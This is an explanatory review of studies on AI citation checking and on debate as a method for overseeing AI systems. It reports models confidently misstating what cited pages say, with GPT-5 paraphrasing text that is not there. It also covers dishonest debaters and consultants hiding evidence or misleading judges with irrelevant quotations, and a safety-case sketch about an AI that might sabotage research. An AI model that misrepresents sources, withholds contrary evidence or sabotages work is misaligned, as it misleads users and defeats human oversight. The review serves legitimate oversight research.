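Five of the six systems in the paper's results were worse at detecting wrong page numbers than misstated content, although the paper concludes that misstated content is the hardest error to detect. The scores for misstated content may also be too high. About three fifths of those errors came from the 300 model-written statements, and a checker that flagged all 300 would have been right 86% of the time.

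### The right case but the wrong page

A citation with the wrong page number is a useful test of whether a model can judge if a source supports a claim. The cited page concerns the right dispute, often in the right legal vocabulary, but usually does not establish the claim. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gave models the text of the cited page, so gaps in a database could not cause errors.

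Verma used about 2,000 citations from US court opinions and 750 from legal briefs, and made bad citations by changing real ones to point to an unrelated case, another case cited in the same document, or a different page of the same case. Each model read the paragraph and the newly cited text, then decided whether the citation supported the claim.

The 14 model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases. They caught 74% to 93% of the cases taken from the same document, which Verma could test only on court opinions. They caught 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

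One altered citation attributed a sentence about analysing statements "in context" to a page about competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation, claiming that the page "explicitly says" something similar and paraphrasing a statement that is not there. It gave this kind of explanation for about two thirds of the errors it missed. A lawyer who read only the explanation would probably trust the citation.

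Most of the wrong-page examples contained a direct quotation. When GPT-5 accepted one of these, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time, so a string match would have caught most of its mistakes. Verma did not test GPT-5 together with a string match, and the match would need to allow for the brackets and ellipses that lawyers use in quotations. It would not catch errors in claims without a quotation.

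Verma instead tried a stricter prompt, instructing the model to look for quoted words on the page, to judge that page and not the general topic, and to claim that the page "expressly states" something only if it does. The table shows results for court opinions.

| Model | Wrong pages caught | With stricter prompt | False alarms | With stricter prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 77.5% | 34.9% | 49.3% |
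| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% | 73.2% | 13.1% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 67.7% | 11.0% | 13.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 51.5% | 4.1% | 5.1% |

Verma concludes that the prompt made models more sceptical of all citations without making them more selective. That matches GPT-4o's results but not those of Claude Opus 4.6, which caught 15 percentage points more of the errors with the prompt, while its false alarm rate rose by one point. On briefs, it caught 23 points more, and false alarms rose by less than two points. It still missed nearly half of the wrong pages in court opinions.

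To check the labels, three legal analysts judged 23 citations from each dataset, some original and some altered, without seeing the labels. They agreed with the labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. Verma later describes this as agreement that the altered citations fail, but the sample also included original ones. The sample is also small. The page an altered citation points to may happen to support the claim, so even a perfect checker would probably not score 100%.

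### Errors in scientific papers

Models may find planted citation errors more easily than genuine mistakes. Huang and colleagues tested models on 1,182 short scientific claims and on 222 real citation sentences from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The models had to decide whether the cited paper supported the sentence, contradicted it or gave too little information to tell.

The researchers scored each model by its average F1 over the three labels, on a scale from 0 to 100. F1 combines recall, the share of a label's true cases that the model finds, with precision, the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct. On the short claims, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that the researchers had trained for the task, scored 87.4, and the best model without such training scored 84.9.

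On the real sentences, the best language model scored 50.7, while SciBERT, an older and much smaller model, scored 53.2. For the "contradicted" label, which included partly accurate citations, they scored 24 and 29 respectively. Real citation sentences often make several points at once, and the training data was small. The test did not include the largest current models, so it does not show how well they would do.

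Before training, Qwen2.5-7B labelled 87% of the short claims as supported. It accepted a claim about vitamin B12 deficiency even though the abstract did not mention the vitamin. Verma found the same reliance on topic in much larger models.

There is much less evidence on whether checkers detect when the rest of a document undermines a claim. Verma's models usually received only the cited page. Huang and colleagues found that one model scored lower with whole articles (35.1) than with the abstract and ten selected sentences (38.1). In law, the context also includes later judgments. CourtListener does not record whether a precedent is still valid, so a checker that relied on it alone could approve an accurate citation to an overruled case.

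### How many flags are right

The share of a checker's flags that are correct depends heavily on how common bad citations are. Suppose that 5 citations out of 100 are bad, and that a checker catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones. On average, it flags 4.5 bad citations and 9.5 good ones, so about a third of its 14 flags are correct.

The table repeats this calculation with measured rates. The last column assumes that 30% of citations are bad, which is close to the share that failed on fidelity in *Verified Misguidance*.

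| Checker and test | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Flags that are right if 5% are bad | If 30% are bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illustration | 90% | 10% | 32% | 79% |
| RefChecker, references (Badalova and Mayr) | 97% | 51% | 9% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2, references (Shi and colleagues) | 78% | 48% | 8% | 41% |
| *CiteAudit*'s own checker, references | 95% | 5% | 49% | 89% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning, wrong pages in briefs (Verma) | 82% | 14% | 23% | 71% |
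| Claude Opus 4.6 with stricter prompt, wrong pages in briefs (Verma) | 77% | 7% | 36% | 82% |

Invented references in published papers are rarer still. Zhao and colleagues estimated that they accounted for 0.39% of references on arXiv by August 2025. At that rate, even with a checker as accurate as *CiteAudit*'s own, only about 7% of flags would be right if all the other references were correct. A publisher that rejected papers because of such flags would mostly reject honest authors.

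The same checker can still save a lot of work. In the example, the 86 unflagged citations include an average of 0.5 bad ones, so the chance that any one of them is bad falls from 5% to 0.6%. A person could check the 14 flagged citations and leave most of the others unchecked if missing an occasional error is acceptable.

### Better citations while writing

Repairing a citation afterwards is safe when the fault is a wrong year or DOI. *citecheck* (2026) describes a prototype that finds the correct record and plans a change to the entry, subject to set rules. But replacing an invented reference with the closest real work would attach the claim to a paper that the writer may never have read, and no later lookup would reveal the problem.

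Other researchers try to prevent bad citations as the model writes. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) required two small open models to follow each claim with a document label and a verbatim quotation. They compared three methods:

- The prompt asks for this format, and nothing enforces it.
- A program restricts each next word fragment. Once the model begins a quotation, it can continue only with text from the document it has named.
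- The model writes freely, and a program then replaces an inexact quotation with the closest passage in the named document.

They measured how well the quoted passages matched reference passages that establish the answer, again by F1.

| Model and questions | Prompt only | Restricted writing | Replacement afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge | 12.8 | 55.1 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, biomedicine | 6.2 | 17.4 | 24.2 |
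| Qwen3-8B, specialist fields | 5.6 | 27.2 | 28.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B, general knowledge | 12.4 | 30.0 | 41.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B, biomedicine | 28.8 | 20.8 | 20.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B, specialist fields | 16.0 | 27.3 | 30.1 |

Both stricter methods helped in five of the six cases, but the scores stayed low outside general knowledge. A program can force a model to quote accurately, but the model may still choose the wrong passage. In the biomedical set, 82% of citations went to the first two of the five documents, compared with 40% if they had been spread evenly. On the general-knowledge questions, about 40% of attempts under the stricter methods failed even after retries, and the system gave no answer.

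A simpler system that wrote the answer first and then searched for matching sentences did better on general knowledge, scoring 75.1. But its citations cannot be faithful in Wallat and colleagues' sense, because it wrote the answer before finding the sources.

Searching again can find missing evidence when the right text is already in the input. In the clinical test by Zhang and colleagues, searching again found the missing evidence for most of the claims that Claude Opus 5's quotations had not fully supported. GPT-4.1 mini ended with full support for only 29% of its claims because it started with so few verbatim quotations.

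A second search helps less when the collection being searched lacks the evidence. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) compared a single search with two methods for deciding whether to keep searching. On two sets with 66 and 62 claims that had evidence to find, the better method completed the evidence for two more claims in the first set and three more in the second, but lost it for one claim in each. On a third set, built from real-world claims, neither method made any difference. Only 39 of the 99 claims in that set that cited a page had all their cited pages in the collection, so more searching could not have completed the evidence for the other 60.

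Models also make mistakes after finding everything they need. In *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026), a question-answering system got 2,758 of 6,000 answers wrong, and in 1,510 of those cases it had read every necessary paragraph. Further searching could therefore have supplied missing evidence for at most the other 45% of errors. Some of the answers marked wrong may have been correct but worded differently, because the scoring required an exact match.

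Training is another way to improve citations. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues' *Teaching Language Models to Support Answers with Verified Quotes* (2022) describes an early example, GopherCite, which supported its answers with verbatim quotations. Yeginbergen and colleagues compared their restricted method with ReClaim, a more recent system that trains one model to write claims and another to select evidence. With Qwen3-8B, ReClaim chose better passages on all three sets of questions, scoring 44.0 on biomedicine against 17.4 for the restricted method. With Gemma 3 12B, it did better on general knowledge but worse on the other two sets, so the benefit depended on the model as well as the training.

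## Debate experiments in which the judge cannot read the source

Debate is meant for cases where an overseer cannot check a citation well by reading the source or running a checker on it, perhaps because the source is too long or too technical. A rival model, which wins by exposing its opponent's errors, does the checking instead. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in 2018 on the theory that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. Many later tests have recreated the overseer's situation by hiding a text from the judge.

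### How the experiments work

The texts usually come from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long documents. Debate researchers use its science fiction stories, which few judges have read, and keep only the hard questions. Most people who had 45 seconds with the story got these questions wrong, while everyone with unlimited time got them right. A debate then has four steps:

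1. The judge sees the question and two answers, one correct and one wrong but tempting.
2. The researchers assign one answer to each of two debaters, who both have the whole story. The debater with the correct answer is the honest debater, and the other has to defend a falsehood.
3. Over several rounds, the debaters present arguments and short quotations and respond to each other.
4. The judge, who never sees the story, chooses an answer.

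*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a comparison with debate. In consultancy, the judge questions a single consultant, who has the story and argues for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as this judge.

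Suppose a story says: "Mara told the crew that she trusted the android. That night she locked its power cell in the safe." The question is whether Mara trusts the android. A dishonest debater quotes "she trusted the android", and the honest debater replies with the next sentence. In consultancy, a consultant assigned the wrong answer would try to avoid mentioning the safe, so the judge would learn about it only by asking the right question.

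### What a verified quotation shows

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical quote tool. The debater puts each quotation between tags, and a program searches the story for it as one unbroken string, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. The judge sees each quotation marked as verified or unverified, depending on whether the program found a match, and is told to trust only verified quotations.

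A verified mark therefore means that the words occur in the story in that order. It does not show that they are relevant to the question, that the debater has chosen the most important passage, or that the surrounding text doesn't change their meaning. "She trusted the android" passes, even though this is only what Mara told the crew. Because the program ignores punctuation, the words would also pass if a character had asked, "She trusted the android?"

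Even so, verified quotations help. Khan and colleagues tested debates with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, in every role. Without quotations, the judge was less accurate because the dishonest debater could lie more easily. The judge was most accurate when debaters could only quote, so explanations in the debaters' own words helped the dishonest side more than the honest one. The researchers kept both quotations and arguments in their main experiments because people find such debates easier to read and real systems also explain themselves.

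Human judges seem to rely heavily on the quotations too. In a survey of 16 judges, 81% said they based their decisions mainly on quotations. Model judges sometimes believed quotations marked as unverified, despite their instructions.

### Debates between people

The first experiments with QuALITY, in 2022, limited human debaters to one or two turns. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) notes that these debates did not significantly improve judges' accuracy.

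Michael and colleagues let the debates run longer. Their 19 participants at New York University, 12 of them from the university's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. In each round, a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotation. Consultants had twice as much space, so that judges saw about the same amount of text in both methods. Judges stated how likely they thought each answer was, and decided when to stop. Their score was:

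Score = log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × number of times the judge continued

A judge who continues twice and ends up 80% sure of the correct answer scores −0.32 − 0.10 = −0.42. A judge who stops immediately scores −1 if they are at 50%, and −4.3 if they are 95% sure of the wrong answer. The rule rewards judges for reporting their real confidence and for ending a session once it stops helping them.

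The researchers also ran sessions in which GPT-4 replaced the human debaters or consultants. People judged all four kinds:

| | Sessions | Judge was right | Average rounds | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| Debate between GPT-4 copies | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

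When human experts argued, judges were right more often in debate than in consultancy (p = 0.04). Debaters revealed an average of 3.5% of the story and consultants 5.8%, so the benefit did not come from quoting more. Michael and colleagues suggest that a judge can give some credit to a claim the opponent fails to refute, whereas a consultant has to back up everything with evidence.

Only the debates between people averaged better than −1, the score for stopping immediately at 50%. The paper attributes the low scores in the other settings to the penalty for continuing. But that penalty is at most 0.2 points over four rounds, and without it human consultancy would still average about −1.04. Judges probably also made some of their mistakes with high confidence, which the scoring rule penalizes heavily.

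Debate showed no benefit when GPT-4 was the debater, partly because GPT-4 was bad at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the correct one. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 also used quotations poorly. In its debates, 35% of the quoted material repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in debates between people.

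The comparison between debate and consultancy was not fully controlled. The debates began in February 2023, but the researchers did not introduce consultancy until June, and the set of debaters changed over those months.

### Why the judges went wrong

Michael and colleagues read every human session in which the judge chose the wrong answer and noted the causes, sometimes several for one session. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater did not present important evidence when it was needed. In a third of the failed debates, the judge contributed to the failure by stopping after one round or immediately after changing their mind, which gave the debaters no chance to respond.

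Michael and colleagues infer from these figures that debate should improve as models do, because better debaters should miss less evidence, while consultancy should get worse, because better consultants should hide evidence more skilfully. But dishonest debaters would also improve, as they acknowledge, and the outcome depends on which side gains more. The samples are also small. The percentages correspond to 13 of 25 consultancies and 11 of 24 debates, so the 46% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

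Khan and colleagues did a similar analysis of debates between models, with 161 wrong judgements. The categories in the two studies are close but not identical:

| Cause of a wrong judgement | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consultancy: the judge could not extract key evidence | 52% | 74% |
| Debate: the honest debater used evidence or quotations poorly | 46% | 67% |
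| Debate: the judge missed a clear argument or key evidence | 38% | 25% |
| Debate: the honest debater did not answer the opponent properly | 21% | 26% |

In many of the failed debates between models, the story contained a passage that clearly proved the correct answer or disproved an opposing claim, but the honest debater did not quote it. A debater can therefore have the whole story and still lose to a misleading quotation because it fails to find the passage that rebuts it. In the example, the judge would choose the wrong answer if the honest debater never mentioned the safe.

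Better selection would not have prevented every error. In 26% of the failed debates, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% it required large inferences or guesses beyond the text. A short quotation can prove that Mara locked up the power cell much more easily than it can prove that she grew more suspicious over the course of a novel.

In consultancy, if the consultant presents no contrary evidence, the judge cannot tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. The reader of a chatbot's answer faces the same uncertainty when all the quotations are accurate and support the same conclusion.

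### Debates between models

Khan and colleagues obtained much better results with model debaters than Michael and colleagues had. Their debater, GPT-4 Turbo, wrote 16 versions of its argument for each turn, and another copy of the model, which could not see the story, picked the most persuasive one. Every debate had three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. Twenty-one people made 953 judgements on 47 questions, and GPT-4 Turbo also served as a judge.

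| Judge | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Unaided judges saw only the question and the two answers. GPT-4 Turbo scored 92.5% when it could read the story itself, so the share of the gap that debate closed was:

(accuracy with debate − unaided accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with the story − unaided accuracy) = (76 − 48) ÷ (92.5 − 48) = 63%

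For consultancy, the same calculation gives 13%. The calculation cannot be done exactly for human judges, because the researchers did not test any who had the story. In the original QuALITY tests, people with the story got 89% of the hard questions right, and Khan and colleagues expect a higher figure for their own, more strictly selected questions.

Human judges also had a fair sense of when to trust their own verdicts. When the researchers discarded every judgement made with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy rose to 94%. Letting judges ask the debaters questions did not help further.

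To find out whether better debaters lead to better judgements, the researchers rated 20 debaters by how often they persuaded a GPT-4 Turbo judge. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. The expected chance that debater 1 beats debater 2 is:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating 2 − rating 1) ÷ 400))

A debater rated 200 points above its opponent should therefore win about 76% of the time. Debates between higher-rated debaters led to more accurate verdicts, because persuasive skill helped the honest side more than the dishonest one. More persuasive consultants, however, made the judge less accurate.

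This is the main evidence that debate might keep working as models improve, but the models' training may have biased the results. Developers train commercial models to be honest, and some debaters conceded when assigned a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues favoured QuALITY partly because its tempting wrong answers made these concessions rarer. Some of the honest side's advantage may still come from models being poor liars, and the researchers say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

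### When there is no hidden text

The judge in a hidden-text debate gets both evidence and criticism, while an unaided judge gets neither, so the improvement from 60% to 88% does not show how much the criticism contributed. Comparing debate with consultancy is more informative, because a consultant also supplies quotations. Another approach is to use questions with no text to hide.

Kenton and colleagues did this on a large scale, with nine tasks and 128 questions for each. Three tasks had an article that only the debaters could read. Five tested general knowledge, science, mathematics or logic without an article, and one combined text with images. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and four models served as judges. Debate produced more accurate judgements than consultancy on every task, but its advantage over a judge answering alone depended on whether there was a hidden article:

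| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, hidden article | Debate compared with answering alone, text tasks without an article |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues give the most weight to the results with GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the debates, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so the debaters knew nothing that it didn't. With the two preferred judges, debate without a hidden text brought a small benefit or none. Khan and colleagues had found something similar. When the debaters and judge were equally capable, debate beat the best result from a model answering alone on only one of ten public benchmarks.

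Even on the tasks with a hidden article, every judge did best when it could read the article. Debaters leave out some useful information when they choose what to show the judge, so an overseer who can read the source should do so.

Kenton and colleagues remained optimistic about debate for two reasons. Current models are trained far more on answering questions than on judging debates, so training them as judges might help. Kenton and colleagues also tested only models prompted to debate, whereas the original proposal is to train models by rewarding them for winning.

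They also warn that consultancy is easy to beat, because the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. When Gemini 1.5 Pro could choose its own side, it chose correctly on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, so a judge who always agreed with it would have been right equally often. Relying on the consultant is dangerous, though, because judges found it about as convincing when it had chosen wrongly.

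In the corresponding version of debate, one model chooses its answer and an opponent argues against it. Judges rejected many more of the wrong choices, but also some of the right ones. In an invented example, judges in consultancy are right 95% of the time when the model has chosen correctly and 20% of the time when it has chosen wrongly, while judges in debate are right 85% and 50% of the time. If the model chooses correctly on 88% of questions, overall accuracy is 86% with consultancy and 81% with debate. If it chooses correctly on 60%, accuracy is 65% with consultancy and 71% with debate. At these rates, debate is more accurate only if the model chooses correctly less than 75% of the time. However, judges accept fewer of the model's errors in debate in both cases, and the purpose of oversight is to catch those errors.

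### A judge who can check a few facts

An overseer might have time to verify a few facts even if reading the whole source is impractical. In a small 2026 experiment, one researcher tested whether such checks improve a judge's decisions. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-length descriptions of three fictional continents and 106 questions about them. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened the economy of a state called the Ossene Compact relative to its rival's. The correct answer was that the blockade had strengthened it, by forcing the Compact to develop iron smelting while the rival lost toll revenue.

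Two copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B debated each question three times with the description in their input. The judge was either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, and could not see the description. It could ask a third copy of the larger model whether the text supported an assertion, instead of using a quote tool. That copy, which the researcher calls an oracle, could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

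| Queries allowed | Llama 3.3 70B as judge | Llama 3 8B as judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

With two queries, the larger judge chose the wrong side in about 30 of 318 debates, compared with six when it could not check anything. The researcher read the debates that the judges got right without queries but wrong with them, and found two main causes.

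In about 60% of these cases for the larger judge, the oracle rejected a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater. For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that a body called the Directorate had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but did not mention a dispute, so the right reply was "not addressed". The oracle answered "no", which made the honest debater look unreliable.

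In about 80% of the smaller judge's cases, it had checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater. The oracle confirmed the statement, and the judge took this as a reason to believe the dishonest side. In the blockade debate, a judge might confirm that the Compact had lost its supply of tin and conclude that its position had weakened, although the shortage led it to develop iron smelting. A quote tool allows the same mistake, because a verified quotation can also be irrelevant.

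The perfect result with twenty queries is weak evidence that enough checking solves the problem, because it comes from only 39 debates, compared with 318 for each of the smaller query limits. A judge that chose the wrong side 5.3% of the time, the rate with five queries, would still get all 39 right about one time in eight. The 39 debates also don't show that twenty queries are better than none, since a judge with a 1.9% error rate would get them all right almost half of the time.

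The researcher finds it hard to say whether the experiment reveals a real weakness of debate. The oracle's false rejections may simply be due to poor design, and the larger judge was already less likely to be misled by irrelevant facts. But people also misunderstand fact checks and put too much trust in statements that are true but irrelevant, so more capable judges may keep making these mistakes. The debaters may also have been too weak to argue convincingly for a false answer, and the smaller judge too weak to follow a good argument.

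The 1.9% error rate without queries suggests that the dishonest debaters were easy to beat. In the published sample debate, the dishonest side accepts the honest side's main fact about iron production and only disputes its importance. Against such an opponent, a judge gains little from checking facts and can still be misled by a wrong or irrelevant answer. Checking might be more useful against a debater that invents facts convincingly, which this experiment did not test.

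### Experiments with newer models

Most of the newer experiments with frontier models do not use a hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate statements about little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The judges had no expertise in these subjects, and the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic.

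Human judges chose the correct statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards (p = 0.028). With consultancy, accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate helped, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing and much lower than the 88% in Khan and colleagues' experiment. The tasks differ too much to explain the gap with confidence. One likely reason is that these judges had false beliefs to overcome, which is not a problem when the questions are about an unfamiliar story. Another is that the debaters had no shared text from which to quote verified evidence.

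The paper also states that the benefit carried over to related questions the judges had not seen debated. Accuracy on those questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 1.0).

Results with model judges were mixed. Without any prompting about prior beliefs, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a decline that could be due to chance (p = 0.068). These judges already knew most of the answers, so they had less to learn from the debates than a judge facing an unfamiliar text would.

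Other recent work tests whether debate can help a weak model reward a stronger one correctly during training. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge sees both the problem and the proposed answer, so it has to verify that answer, not recover hidden source material. *When does debate help a weak judge?* uses a similar design for code and logic problems. One model proposes and defends an answer, and a critic decides independently whether to agree. Because the critic can agree, it does not have to argue for a falsehood, unlike one of the debaters in the QuALITY experiments.

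Little of this work requires debaters to find their own documents. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) comes close because its judges assessed claims about COVID-19 without seeing the underlying articles. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) studies how to grade debate systems that retrieve evidence. Frontier models often agreed strongly on grades, partly because models from the same family tend to grade alike. Accuracy estimates based on this agreement did not reliably match the official results, and the largest gap was on "quality", the conversational rule against saying what is false or lacks evidence.

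## What unreliable use of sources means for debate as oversight

These experiments build on the claim in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If it holds, a debater that misuses a source should lose, and training debaters to win should teach them to use sources honestly. Irving and colleagues call the claim empirical, since it may hold for some questions and judges but not others.

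### Why an opponent should expose a misused source

The argument for debate is that a judge can settle a very large question by checking one small part of it. Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below a trillion, and Bob says her total is wrong. The judge cannot count them. But Alice must split her total between the two halves of the range, and if the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too. Bob says which one, and Alice must split that count again. After about 40 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. Bob cannot win if Alice's first total was right and she splits it correctly each time.

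A dispute about a source can narrow in the same way, from a book's argument to the wording of one sentence. If a debater claims that the historian Ellen Varga blames the railway for ruining the canal towns, the opponent can quote her next sentence, in which she rejects that view.

Irving and colleagues also put this in terms of complexity theory. A judge who can only check a proposed solution can handle problems in the class NP. With perfect debaters, the same judge can handle problems in PSPACE, which contains NP and is thought to be far larger. They call this an analogy, because real models will not debate perfectly.

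The original theory could also require an impossibly large amount of computation from the honest debater. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only a manageable amount, even if its opponent uses far more. When debaters argue from documents, the honest debater's corresponding work is finding the passage that refutes a false claim.

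Debate also requires evidence that nobody can fake. Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin. In debates about a hidden text, the quote tool meets this requirement.

Their own experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image. One named the correct digit and the other named a wrong one. They then took turns revealing pixels until the judge, a small image classifier, had seen four or six. The pixels were genuine, but the dishonest debater could pick misleading ones, much as a debater can pick misleading quotations. With six random pixels, the judge alone named the right digit 59.4% of the time, while the honest debater won 88.9% of the debates. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

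These comparisons overstate the benefit of debate, because the judge chose between only two digits in the debates but among ten when it worked alone. In a second version, the judge could name any digit in the debates too, and the dishonest debater won whenever the judge was wrong. The honest debater won 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Those results are still better than the judge's with random pixels, even though this version also let the dishonest debater change its claim partway through.

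Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9, probably because debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. An honest debater could have disproved an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, but the rules did not allow it. Quotations have the same limitation. If a debater claims that a trial report shows a drug to be safe, and the report never mentions safety, the opponent has no sentence to quote in reply.

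### What an opponent can and cannot catch

Debate adds little protection against fabricated references and altered quotations, because a title search or a string match usually exposes them. An opponent can still save the judge work by pointing out which reference to look up, since the automatic tools also flag many valid references.

When a quotation supports only part of a claim, the gap is often visible in the debate itself. If a claim says a patient should start a drug at 12 weeks but the quotation gives only the dose, a careful judge can notice what is missing, and the opponent can point it out. But the missing evidence may be elsewhere in the source, as it usually was for Claude Opus 5 in the clinical test. A dishonest debater can then attack a true claim for its poor quotation, and the honest debater must use part of its next turn to find a better one.

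Debate should be most useful against quotations taken out of context, which the usual checks miss. An opponent with access to the source can quote the sentence that changes the meaning, a short correction that the quote tool can verify. This fails if the opponent overlooks the omission or the judge does not see why the extra sentence matters, and both happened in the hidden-text debates.

How much a debater risks by quoting out of context depends on the rules. Irving and colleagues suggest telling judges to punish a statement the opponent has shown to be misleading, even if the debate then leaves the original question unanswered. Their original rules also made a debater lose automatically if caught in a lie. Michael and colleagues dropped that rule, so their results do not show how well it would deter debaters from misusing sources.

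An opponent can also supply evidence that a one-sided answer leaves out, if it can find that evidence. But when the evidence is mixed, two debaters assigned opposite answers have no reason to say so, and models tend to choose a side anyway. In the 2018 debate proposal, debaters choose their own positions, and the judge rewards a debater that admits ignorance and shows that the ignorance is justified. Most later experiments assign the positions. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) argues that even when the verdict is correct, debaters can still choose which true evidence to show.

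If both debaters misread a source in the same way, nobody corrects the mistake. Many experiments use two copies of one model, which are likely to make the same errors because they have the same weights. Different models can share errors too. When Codex and NotebookLM classified articles about the Spanish plume, Codex wrongly treated 66 of the 84 passing mentions as substantial discussions and NotebookLM wrongly treated 65 that way, so they made the same mistake on at least 47 articles.

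Two debaters that were free to choose their positions would agree about those 47 articles, and the judge would hear no objection. Assigning positions would force one of them to argue for the correct answer, but that debater might not recognise the evidence for it.

### How much error would survive

A simple calculation shows how these chances combine. Let m be the share of a debater's readings that are wrong, c the chance that the opponent catches a wrong reading, and j the chance that the judge credits the correction. A misreading is put right only if both of the last two happen:

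Surviving error = m × (1 − c × j)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that m is 20% and that c and j are both 80%. Out of 100 readings, 20 are wrong. The opponent catches 16 of these, and the judge credits the correction in 12.8 cases, which leaves an error rate of 7.2%. Two fairly reliable steps can therefore still leave more than a third of the misreadings uncorrected. If the debaters share every misreading, c is zero and the error rate stays at 20%, however good the judge is. If they share half of them, the error rate is 13.6%.

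The formula assumes that every misreading is equally easy to catch, that the judge is equally likely to credit every correction, and that the opponent does not run out of space when there are many mistakes to answer. It also assumes that a debater never talks the judge out of a correct reading. This last assumption is the most doubtful, because a dishonest debater is trying to do exactly that. If h is the chance that it succeeds, the formula becomes:

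Total error = m × (1 − c × j) + (1 − m) × h

With h at 5%, the error in the first example rises from 7.2% to 11.2%. With h at 16%, it is 20%, the same as without debate.

How much error is acceptable depends on what the debate is for. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) considers an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. The argument that such a system is safe rests on four claims: the system has become good at debate, being good at debate implies being mostly honest, the system stays honest once in use, and its setting can tolerate some errors. If both debaters misread a source in the same way, the first three claims can still hold, because neither debater is lying. The safety argument then depends on whether the setting can tolerate that error.

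### Debate on contested claims

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* gives a rough measure of how often debate corrects a judge and how often it misleads one. Two GPT-4o debaters, each with relevant reference sources, argued over 121 claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. The 68 human judges, half with mainstream views about the pandemic and half with sceptical ones, answered before and after each debate or consultancy. The table shows how often they were right.

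| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

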